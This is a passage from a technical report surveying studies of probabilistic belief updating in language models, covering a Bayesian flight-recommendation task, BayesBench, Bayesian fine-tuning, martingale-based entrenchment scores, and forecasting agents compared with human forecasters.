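Murphy's program did the updating for the model. Another approach is to train the model to update by imitating an exact Bayesian calculation. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a booking assistant that has to work out what a customer wants from the flights she picks.

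### The flight task

In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The simulated user then reveals which flight she prefers, but never why. To measure what the model has learned, the researchers test it after each round on 100 new sets of three flights.

Each user has a weight of −1 (a strong preference for low values), −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. She scores each flight by multiplying each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, by its weight and adding up the results, then picks the flight with the highest score. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

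A program called the Bayesian Assistant computes the exact solution. It starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. The likelihood of a choice is 1 for a user who would have made it and 0 for any other, so each update rules out the users who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The program then averages the preference weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

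Suppose only two users are possible. The thrifty one has weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration, and the hurried one has the reverse. The three flights differ only in these two features:

| Flight | Duration | Price | Thrifty user's score | Hurried user's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.825 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.675 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.750 |

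Each of the two possible users starts with a probability of 0.5, so the Assistant recommends Flight 2. The customer picks Flight 1, which a thrifty user would never do. The posterior for the hurried user is therefore (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. If both users would pick the same flight, both likelihoods would be 1 and the Assistant would learn nothing. With 624 possible users, several can remain possible after five rounds, and the Assistant then predicts the choice correctly 81 percent of the time.

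This isn't quite the best performance any system could achieve, though Qiu and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the user weakly prefers expensive flights (+0.5) and a 40 percent chance that she strongly prefers cheap ones (−1). The average weight is −0.1, so the Assistant recommends the cheapest flight, although she will probably pick the most expensive.

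### Untrained models and people

The table shows accuracy on new flights, in percent. Guessing would get 33.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most models hardly improved after the first round, and Gemma 2 9B did no better with 30 rounds. The 720 people who played the assistant improved by 8 points, more than most models but much less than the Bayesian Assistant. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and none is a reasoning model. Written reasoning helped a lot in ProteinWorld and might help here too, although asking Gemma to think step by step raised its accuracy only from 37 to 39 percent.

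Low accuracy can come from a failure to update or from a failure to turn beliefs into the right choice. When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user, its accuracy rose by only one percentage point. They also asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and had a program choose flights from those ratings. Accuracy rose from 37 to 48 percent for Gemma and from 51 to 57 percent for Gemini, so both had learned more about the user than their recommendations showed.

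Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, attributes the failures to simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That explanation fits Gemini, whose prior was that users prefer cheap, short flights. Gemma's prior was mostly that users have no preference about price. But its accuracy rose to about 60 percent on simulated users whose preferences matched those of real people, so it probably relied on assumptions about typical travellers.

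### Knowing the viewer but not the rating: BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found a similar gap between learning about a person and using what was learned. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of task:

- In estimation, the model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and gives the probability that the next one will be heads.
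- In prediction, it sees a user's ratings of 50 films, one at a time. It has to infer which of four types of viewer the user is and predict the rating of another film.
- In the third kind, a person's way of talking colours the evidence. For example, a patient may exaggerate or play down symptoms, and the model has to judge how urgent the case is.

The film task has an exact posterior for both the type and the rating. The table shows how far each model's distributions were from these posteriors, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 100 means they don't overlap.

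| Model | Error on type of viewer | Error on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were generally better at identifying the viewer and worse at predicting the rating. Overconfidence could explain this. If the exact probability of four stars is 35 percent and a model is certain of four stars, its error is 65 percentage points, even if four stars is the most likely rating. The coin task also fits this explanation, since larger models often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while smaller ones stayed too close to the middle.

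The film task was also harder for the models than for the exact calculation, which had each type's rating for the film to be predicted. The prompt gave each type's average rating for the 50 films but left out that film, and it replaced titles and genres with labels such as "Item 14". A model could therefore identify the type perfectly and still not know how that type rates the film. Some of the rating error comes from this missing information rather than from a failure to use a belief. But every model got the same prompt, so this alone doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse. They should have responded to the missing information by spreading their probability more widely.

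Some models predicted ratings modestly better when told which type they had judged most likely. In the medical task, the strongest models gave the patient's true communication style a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation, but the models' errors about urgency stayed roughly the same. Even with patients who described their symptoms accurately, models misjudged between 54 and 95 percent of the "urgent" cases, often by calling them emergencies. Some of this may be caution, since missing an emergency is worse than a needless trip to hospital.

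How the evidence is divided into messages also affects the error. Qwen 3B's average error on the coins was 26 percentage points with one flip per message and 15 with ten. The exact posterior depends only on the flips, so the difference comes entirely from how they were grouped.

### Learning from an assistant that makes mistakes

Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate one of two assistants. One is an "oracle" that knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight she will pick. The other is the Bayesian Assistant, which makes many mistakes in the early rounds because it has little evidence. Both training sets contained ten conversations about flights with each of the 624 users. The researchers then tested the models on flights, on hotels, and on real products from an online shop. The table gives percent accuracy after five rounds.

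| Task | Model | Untrained | Oracle training | Bayesian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
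| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Bayesian training did better in every row, although the difference for Qwen on shopping is within the noise. Training directly on shopping conversations gave 81 to 84 percent, so the skill learned on flights transferred well but not completely.

Imitating the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones, works better than imitating correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that these guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs as evidence arrives. In the two-user example, the oracle would first recommend Flight 1 to half the customers and Flight 2 to the other half, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. The Bayesian Assistant would first recommend Flight 2 to all of them.

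In principle, though, oracle training should also produce a good Bayesian. A model that predicted the oracle's answers as well as possible would give each flight the exact probability that the user will pick it, given the conversation so far. The Bayesian Assistant may work better in practice simply because its answers are easier to learn, since the same conversation nearly always leads to the same recommendation.

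In a further experiment with Gemma, replacing 40 percent of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones cut the trained model's accuracy from 61 to 45 percent, so mistakes don't help by themselves. In another, a model trained on answers from a Bayesian Assistant with a badly wrong prior still reached 66 percent accuracy, so the Assistant's advantage doesn't depend on a prior that correctly treats all 624 users as equally common. Both results fit the researchers' explanation, but they also fit the simpler one, since random errors make the answers harder to predict.

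The trained models even predicted the choices of 500 real people better than the Bayesian Assistant did. These people's choices matched their stated preferences only 60 percent of the time, while the Assistant assumes that users always follow their preferences. A single careless choice can therefore make it permanently rule out the correct set of preferences. This is another case where an exact calculation gives poor results because the likelihoods are wrong, and an Assistant that allowed for careless choices might have outperformed the trained models.

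### "As Bayesian as their beliefs allow"

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the two kinds of training had changed inside the same models, focusing on Gemma. In the fifth round, the Bayesian-trained version agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time and the oracle-trained version 69 percent. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, which is correct because the order of the choices carries no information.

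The researchers used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The Bayesian-trained model's decoded beliefs were closer to the exact posterior. To test whether a model used these beliefs, the researchers averaged its activity over conversations that pointed to a particular preference, such as short flights, and blended that average into its activity in other conversations. If the model used the beliefs, its recommendation should change only when the Bayesian Assistant's would. A model that never changes its answer would score 50 percent on this test. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77 percent and the oracle-trained model 52 percent. The oracle-trained model's score rose to 61 percent when the researchers gave it the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs, so better beliefs explain only part of the gap.

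The phrase in the title comes from another comparison. A program took the decoded beliefs and chose flights by the Bayesian Assistant's own rule:

| Gemma version | Model's own agreement with the Assistant | Program using its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-trained | 84% | 86% |
| Oracle-trained | 69% | 78% |

The Bayesian-trained model chose almost as well as its decoded beliefs permitted. This suggests that most of its remaining disagreement with the Assistant came from imperfect beliefs rather than a failure to act on them. The oracle-trained model had useful information that it didn't fully use.

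This conclusion depends on the probes, because a better probe might decode more accurate beliefs. That would raise the 86 percent and show that the model leaves more information unused than it appears to. The pattern also held for Llama, where the program added 3 points after Bayesian training and 10 after oracle training, but not for Qwen, where it added 7 and 6. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the trained model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

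They also tested how the model combines the rounds. Agreement fell to 68 percent when they restricted the model to combining all the earlier choices at the end, and to 56 percent when they restricted it to passing a belief from one round to the next. The model therefore seems to rely more on rereading the earlier choices than on carrying a belief forward. If so, the training may be less helpful for agents like those in ABBEL, which keep only a written note.

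### Updating or a habit?

A model can learn to make good choices without learning to form good beliefs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Suppose a needless hail warning carries a loss of 3 and a missed hailstorm a loss of 7, so a forecaster should warn when the probability of hail is above 0.3. The true probability is 0.4, but the model's stated probability is 0.2. If the model acts on that belief, it doesn't warn, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Warning would have an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the wrong belief adds 1.0. If the model warns anyway, it avoids this extra loss, but its choice didn't follow from its stated belief.

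Training Qwen3 8B only on decisions improved its decisions on all three of the researchers' tasks, but made its stated probabilities only slightly more accurate. The training helped much less when the model had to state a probability before deciding. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. That is plausible but not certain, because the model may have formed a better belief without learning to express it in numbers.

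After Bayesian training, flights chosen using Gemma's stated ratings of the user's preferences were right 72 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. For Llama, the same measure rose from 47 to 72 percent. The training conversations contained only recommendations, so this is good evidence that both models learned something about the user and not just which flight to name. Qwen's recommendations improved from 37 to 68 percent, but flights chosen using its stated ratings improved only from 34 to 36 percent, so it looks much more like Qwen learned a shortcut for naming the right flight.

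Transfer to hotels and shopping is weaker evidence of updating than it may seem. In every task, a person with fixed tastes picks her favourite from a few options. A model could do fairly well by recommending whatever most resembles her earlier choices. This strategy would work for shirts as well as flights, and the order of the rounds would not affect it.

A better test would keep the flights the same and change what the choice means. In the two-user example, the customer picks Flight 1 and the prompt explains how she chose:

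| How she chose Flight 1 | Exact probability that she is the hurried user |
|---|---|
| She always picks her favourite | 1 |
| She picks her favourite nine times in ten, otherwise one of the other two at random | 0.95 |
| She drew lots | 0.50 |
| She had to name her least favourite | 0 |

A model that updates would give different probabilities in the four cases, while a model that favours flights like the one she chose would rate her as hurried in all of them. The researcher should ask for the probability as well as a recommendation, since Gemma recommended flights badly even when it was given the right beliefs. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues report such a test. The models they trained all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it remains open whether larger models would learn the general rule.

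## Forecasts revised over time: predictable changes and real outcomes

Nobody can compute the exact probability that a bill will pass or that a company will go public by March, so a model's forecast of such an event has no reference posterior like the ones in ProteinWorld or the flight task. Researchers can still check whether the model's revisions tend to go in a predictable direction and, once the outcome is known, whether those revisions brought the forecast closer to it.

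### Expecting to change your mind

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70 percent chance of passing, but thinks that after reading more about it she is equally likely to end up at 90 percent or 66 percent. The average of those two is 78 percent, so her forecast should already be 78 percent. If she believes 70 percent, her possible later forecasts have to average 70 percent, for example with equal chances of reaching 90 and 50.

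This is the martingale property from the start of the report. It holds only when nobody has secretly selected the evidence to push her one way. If the bill's sponsor sends her only the favourable articles and she takes them for a fair sample, she will reach 90 percent every time, even though she weighs each article correctly. The property holds again if she knows about the selection and allows for it. The test therefore doesn't suit experiments in which the tester fixes the direction of the evidence, such as Jhang's experiments with added sentences.

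### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned the property into a measurement, the Martingale Score. They collect many pairs of starting and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The score is the slope M, which should be zero for a Bayesian because the starting belief shouldn't predict the change. If M is 0.05 and the constant is −0.025, a belief of 0.50 stays where it is on average, 0.90 rises to 0.92 and 0.10 falls to 0.08. He et al. call this pattern entrenchment, since the model moves further towards whichever side it already favoured. With a negative slope, high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

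They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. GPT-4o assigned a number to the belief expressed at each step. The table gives the slopes for step-by-step reasoning with no special prompt.

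| Model | Forecasts | ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

All but the first of these slopes are statistically distinguishable from zero. Each applies to a single step of reasoning, so even small slopes can add up. If a slope of 0.05 applied at ten steps in a row, a belief of 0.70 would climb to about 0.83 without any new information.

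The researchers also tried a prompt that encouraged critical thinking and one that told the model to stick to its initial view. Across these two conditions and the one with no added prompt, 51 of the 54 slopes for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The average slope was 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.075 with no added prompt, so asking for open-mindedness made hardly any difference. The three negative slopes all came from paper acceptance with the prompt to stick to the initial view, which is surprising because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. With debate, 12 of the 18 slopes for forecasts were negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

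On forecasts, set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent, and a slope of 0.04 to a score slightly worse. The researchers conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. The link held after they adjusted for model, prompt and type of reasoning, but it is still a correlation between set-ups, and a model with little information about a question may both produce one-sided reasoning and forecast badly. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a link for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

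A positive slope could also come from writing style alone. People often open an argument cautiously and end it with a firm conclusion, and models learned to write from people. If a model hedges its first sentence but not its last, a judge that reads the text will record a rising belief even if the model would have bet at the same odds throughout.

### Random error in the first reading

Errors in reading the belief can bias the slope in the opposite direction. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.60, but the judge sometimes misreads it. If the judge reads 0.70 at the start and 0.60 at the end, the belief appears to have fallen by 0.10. If the first reading is 0.50 instead, the belief appears to have risen by 0.10. High first readings therefore tend to be followed by apparent falls and low ones by apparent rises, which makes the slope negative even though the belief never changed.

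Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If the reading errors are independent of one another and of the belief, then with enough data:

measured slope = (covariance of true change and true belief − error variance) / (variance of true belief + error variance)

Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions (variance 0.04) and reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 (variance 0.0025). A perfect Bayesian, whose true covariance is zero, would have a measured slope of −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. A model with a true slope of +0.05 has a true covariance of 0.002, so its measured slope would be (0.002 − 0.0025) / 0.0425, or about −0.01, and the reading error would completely hide its entrenchment.

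As far as random error goes, the positive slopes that He and colleagues found are, if anything, too low. GPT-4o's slope of +0.002 on forecasts and the slightly negative slopes in debates are harder to interpret, because they could come from models that don't entrench or from entrenchment that reading errors cancelled out. This reasoning assumes that the errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the judge misreads a model in the same way at the start and the end, the error drops out of the change and only pulls the slope towards zero.

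The remedy that Akke and colleagues propose needs three readings instead of two. They divide the covariance between the latest change and the reading before it started by the covariance between the two earlier readings:

corrected slope = Cov(third − second, first) / Cov(second, first)

The first reading's error is unrelated to the errors in the other two, so the bias disappears. They tested this on a simulated exact Bayesian with random error added to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have wrongly suggested that the Bayesian overreacted, while the corrected slope was +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Errors also bias Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with uncertainty by adding to the apparent movement, and a similar correction fixed this.

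The researchers applied both corrections in a study of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that chose laboratory experiments in batches. A judge read the models' reasoning and estimated their beliefs, such as how likely they thought each solvent was to belong to the best recipe. The slopes were negative and the beliefs moved too much for every model at every step. The researchers conclude that the models overreact to data rather than entrench their beliefs.

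The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The models that entrenched were reasoning without new information, while these models received fresh results after each batch. But a negative slope can also come from overconfident initial forecasts, even when the forecaster doesn't overreact. The martingale property holds for averages weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, whereas a researcher averages over actual outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says 90 percent for events that happen 70 percent of the time and 10 percent for events that happen 30 percent of the time. She then learns the outcomes and correctly moves to 100 or 0. Her average belief still goes from 90 to 70 in the first group and from 10 to 30 in the second, which gives a slope of −0.5. The movement test would also wrongly indicate overreaction, because her average movement is 0.25 while her uncertainty falls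 by only 0.09.

Overconfident starting beliefs could therefore account for some of the apparent overreaction in the laboratory tasks. At the first update, the models were revising beliefs based only on background knowledge, and those beliefs moved about three times as far as they did at later updates. A researcher who knows the outcomes can distinguish overconfident starting beliefs from overreaction by checking whether the starting beliefs were calibrated.

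### Asking the same question again and again

Researchers can also test how a model's predictions change when it reads its own answers and receives no outside evidence. Falck and colleagues did this in 2024 with artificial data such as coin flips and found that the predictions drifted. *From Drift to Coherence* applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

In prompted predictive resampling, researchers prompt a model to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line. Before each line, they record the exact probability of every option, then let the model draw an answer, which becomes part of the text it sees next. The probabilities may change from line to line, but under Bayesian updating the expected changes have to average to zero. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.60 and drawing an A raises that to 0.70, then drawing anything else has to lower it to 0.45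 on average, because 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60.

On a question from a common-sense test, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn from the model in the ordinary way removed most of the early drift. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones reduced the drift further.

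Measuring drift doesn't require the right answers, but the researchers had them for these questions, so they could also check whether steadier probabilities were better calibrated. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) on three sets of questions.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated, no seeds | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
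| Repeated, five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Five seeds halved the error on the first set, left it unchanged on the second and nearly doubled it on the third. Only fine-tuning with five seeds had a lower error on all three sets than asking a single question. Repetition without seeds also cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 78 to 50 percent. According to the paper, reducing drift doesn't guarantee calibration.

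The later stability is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that a list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. But if the model were simply continuing the pattern of letters in that list, its answers would also stabilize, whether or not they were correct.

### A forecasting agent with written beliefs

The forecasting agent that Murphy built has to deal with real evidence. Earlier in the report it appeared as the method that beat an explicit application of Bayes' rule. It has up to ten steps, in which it can search the web, open pages or look up data. At each step, a single reply contains both the next action and an updated belief state, which records:

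- a probability for the event
- a confidence level of low, medium or high
- the main evidence for and against
- questions still open

The reply must also explain why the probability changed. Unlike the agents in ABBEL, this agent normally also keeps its full history. The system runs the agent five separate times on each question and combines the final probabilities.

Murphy tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of forecasting systems. Half came from prediction markets and similar sites, and for these the agent received the current market price or crowd forecast. The other half were about whether a figure such as a share price would rise. The score is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50. The table compares the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Cassi, one of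 the leading systems on ForecastBench in April 2026, and with a baseline that copies the market price or uses past frequencies.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Data questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Price or past frequency | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

The agent's overall lead over both is statistically significant, and about two thirds of it comes from the data questions. On market questions, its advantage over copying the price could be due to chance.

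To find out what the belief state contributes, Murphy ran the same agent without it. Both versions kept their full history.

| Model | Overall, without belief state | Effect of adding it | Effect on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Removing the belief state therefore lowered the two Gemini models' scores by 2 to 3 points but didn't lower GPT-5.4's. Murphy doesn't know why. Without a belief state, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4 on market questions, worse than if they had copied the price they were given, so writing a probability at every step may have kept the Gemini models from moving away from a good starting point. Their five runs also agreed much more closely with each other when they used the belief state, with the typical spread on market questions falling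 from about 0.10 to 0.03. Staying near the price can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemini models scored somewhat higher with the belief state than the price itself did.

In a smaller experiment relevant to the dropped facts in ABBEL, Murphy compared the normal agent on 92 questions with one that kept only its latest belief state and newest observation. The version with less memory scored 75.1 and the normal one 72.7, a difference that could be chance. Discarding the history did no visible harm here, possibly because forecasting needs less memory than Mastermind.

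### Scoring an update by the outcome

These scores grade the last probability. The same arithmetic can grade a single revision, by comparing the Brier score before the evidence with the score after it:

gain = (probability before − outcome)² − (probability after − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 0.30 probability of passing, then learns that a committee has approved it, and the right probability is now 0.60. The table shows her gain for three possible responses to the news.

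| Probability after the news | Gain if the bill passes | Gain if it fails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.33 | −0.27 | +0.09 |
| 0.95 | +0.49 | −0.81 | −0.03 |

The correct update improves the score most on average. Jumping to 0.95 scores worse on average than ignoring the news, even though it moves the forecast in the right direction and scores best whenever the bill passes.

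A single case therefore proves little. With the correct update, the gain in one case is either +0.33 or −0.27, and the average gain of 0.09 reaches three times its standard error only after about 100 independent cases. Comparing forecasts on the same question before and after the update does remove differences in difficulty between questions, which Murphy found to explain 62 percent of the variation in scores.

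Murphy's paper follows one run step by step, in which an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it didn't. The probability started at 0.50, fell to 0.05 after a search suggested that renamings usually fail, and rose to 0.65 when the agent found that the president had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there for seven steps, then dropped to 0.28 when the agent submitted its forecast. The formula scores the three changes at +0.25, −0.42 and +0.34.

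The second change has the worst score but is the easiest to defend, because an official order makes a new label more likely. The last change has a good score, but the agent made it without new evidence. It had already found signs that the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to replace, but it gave those signs weight only when it had to commit. A Bayesian would have lowered the probability when the signs appeared. We can tell from outcomes that an agent's revisions help on average, but we need the record of each step to tell whether the evidence caused them.

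On the 80 questions in the comparison with Bayes' rule, the agent gained an average of 0.048 per question from its full sequence of searches and its reasoning about them combined.

### Keeping the answer out of the evidence

All of this fails if the agent can find out what happened. Testing on past events is quick because the outcomes are known, but a web page written after the event may reveal the answer. The resulting change in the forecast looks the same as a very good update. If a page takes the probability from 0.30 to 0.98 for an event that did happen, the gain is 0.49. One such leak in every ten questions adds about 0.05 to the average gain, as much as the whole gain from searching in the 80 questions above.

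Murphy used models whose stated training data ended before the forecast dates and added four defences:

1. The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
2. A second model reads each result and discards any that mention later events, since a page with an old date may contain newer text.
3. Data tools cut off their series at the forecast date.
4. The system blocks web addresses where the question's answer would appear.

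A different model then audited 2,272 search results. It flagged only 1.5 percent of those that had reached the agent, but those results appeared in 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The filter had also removed 577 results that the auditor considered clean, so the agent had less evidence than a live forecaster would have had. A date limit can also miss later information, because a data series that ends at the right date may include revisions that statistical agencies made afterward.

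Another sensible check is to drop every question with a flagged result and see whether the gain remains. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, limits the problem by having them research past questions in a fixed collection of web pages instead of the live web. The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

### Models against human forecasters

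Metaculus runs tournaments of that kind, in which automated forecasters ("bots") compete and a team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' score against the professionals in each season, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Team of the ten best bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
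| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Human professionals still took the top four individual places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten bots, at −12.1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

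The best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people, but a final score can't establish that they also revise their beliefs well.

One reason is that a forecaster can copy the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters on ForecastBench that scored worse than the market price they had received, and found none that beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. A program that repeats the price would outscore nearly all the forecasters on those questions without weighing any evidence, because the traders have already done the updating.

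Errors along the way can also cancel out. A forecaster who goes straight from 0.30 to 0.60 gets the same final score as one who first jumps to 0.95 and then drops to 0.60, but anyone who acted on the 0.95 would have been badly misled. An agent can even avoid revision entirely by researching the question from scratch each time and never using its earlier probability.

Metaculus says its normal bot tournaments don't require participants to update their forecasts, so they aren't designed to show how forecasts change over time. Its Market Pulse tournament requires continuous updates while a question is open, which makes its records more useful. Researchers could get the before-and-after pairs they need by matching each change in those forecasts to the news that preceded it.
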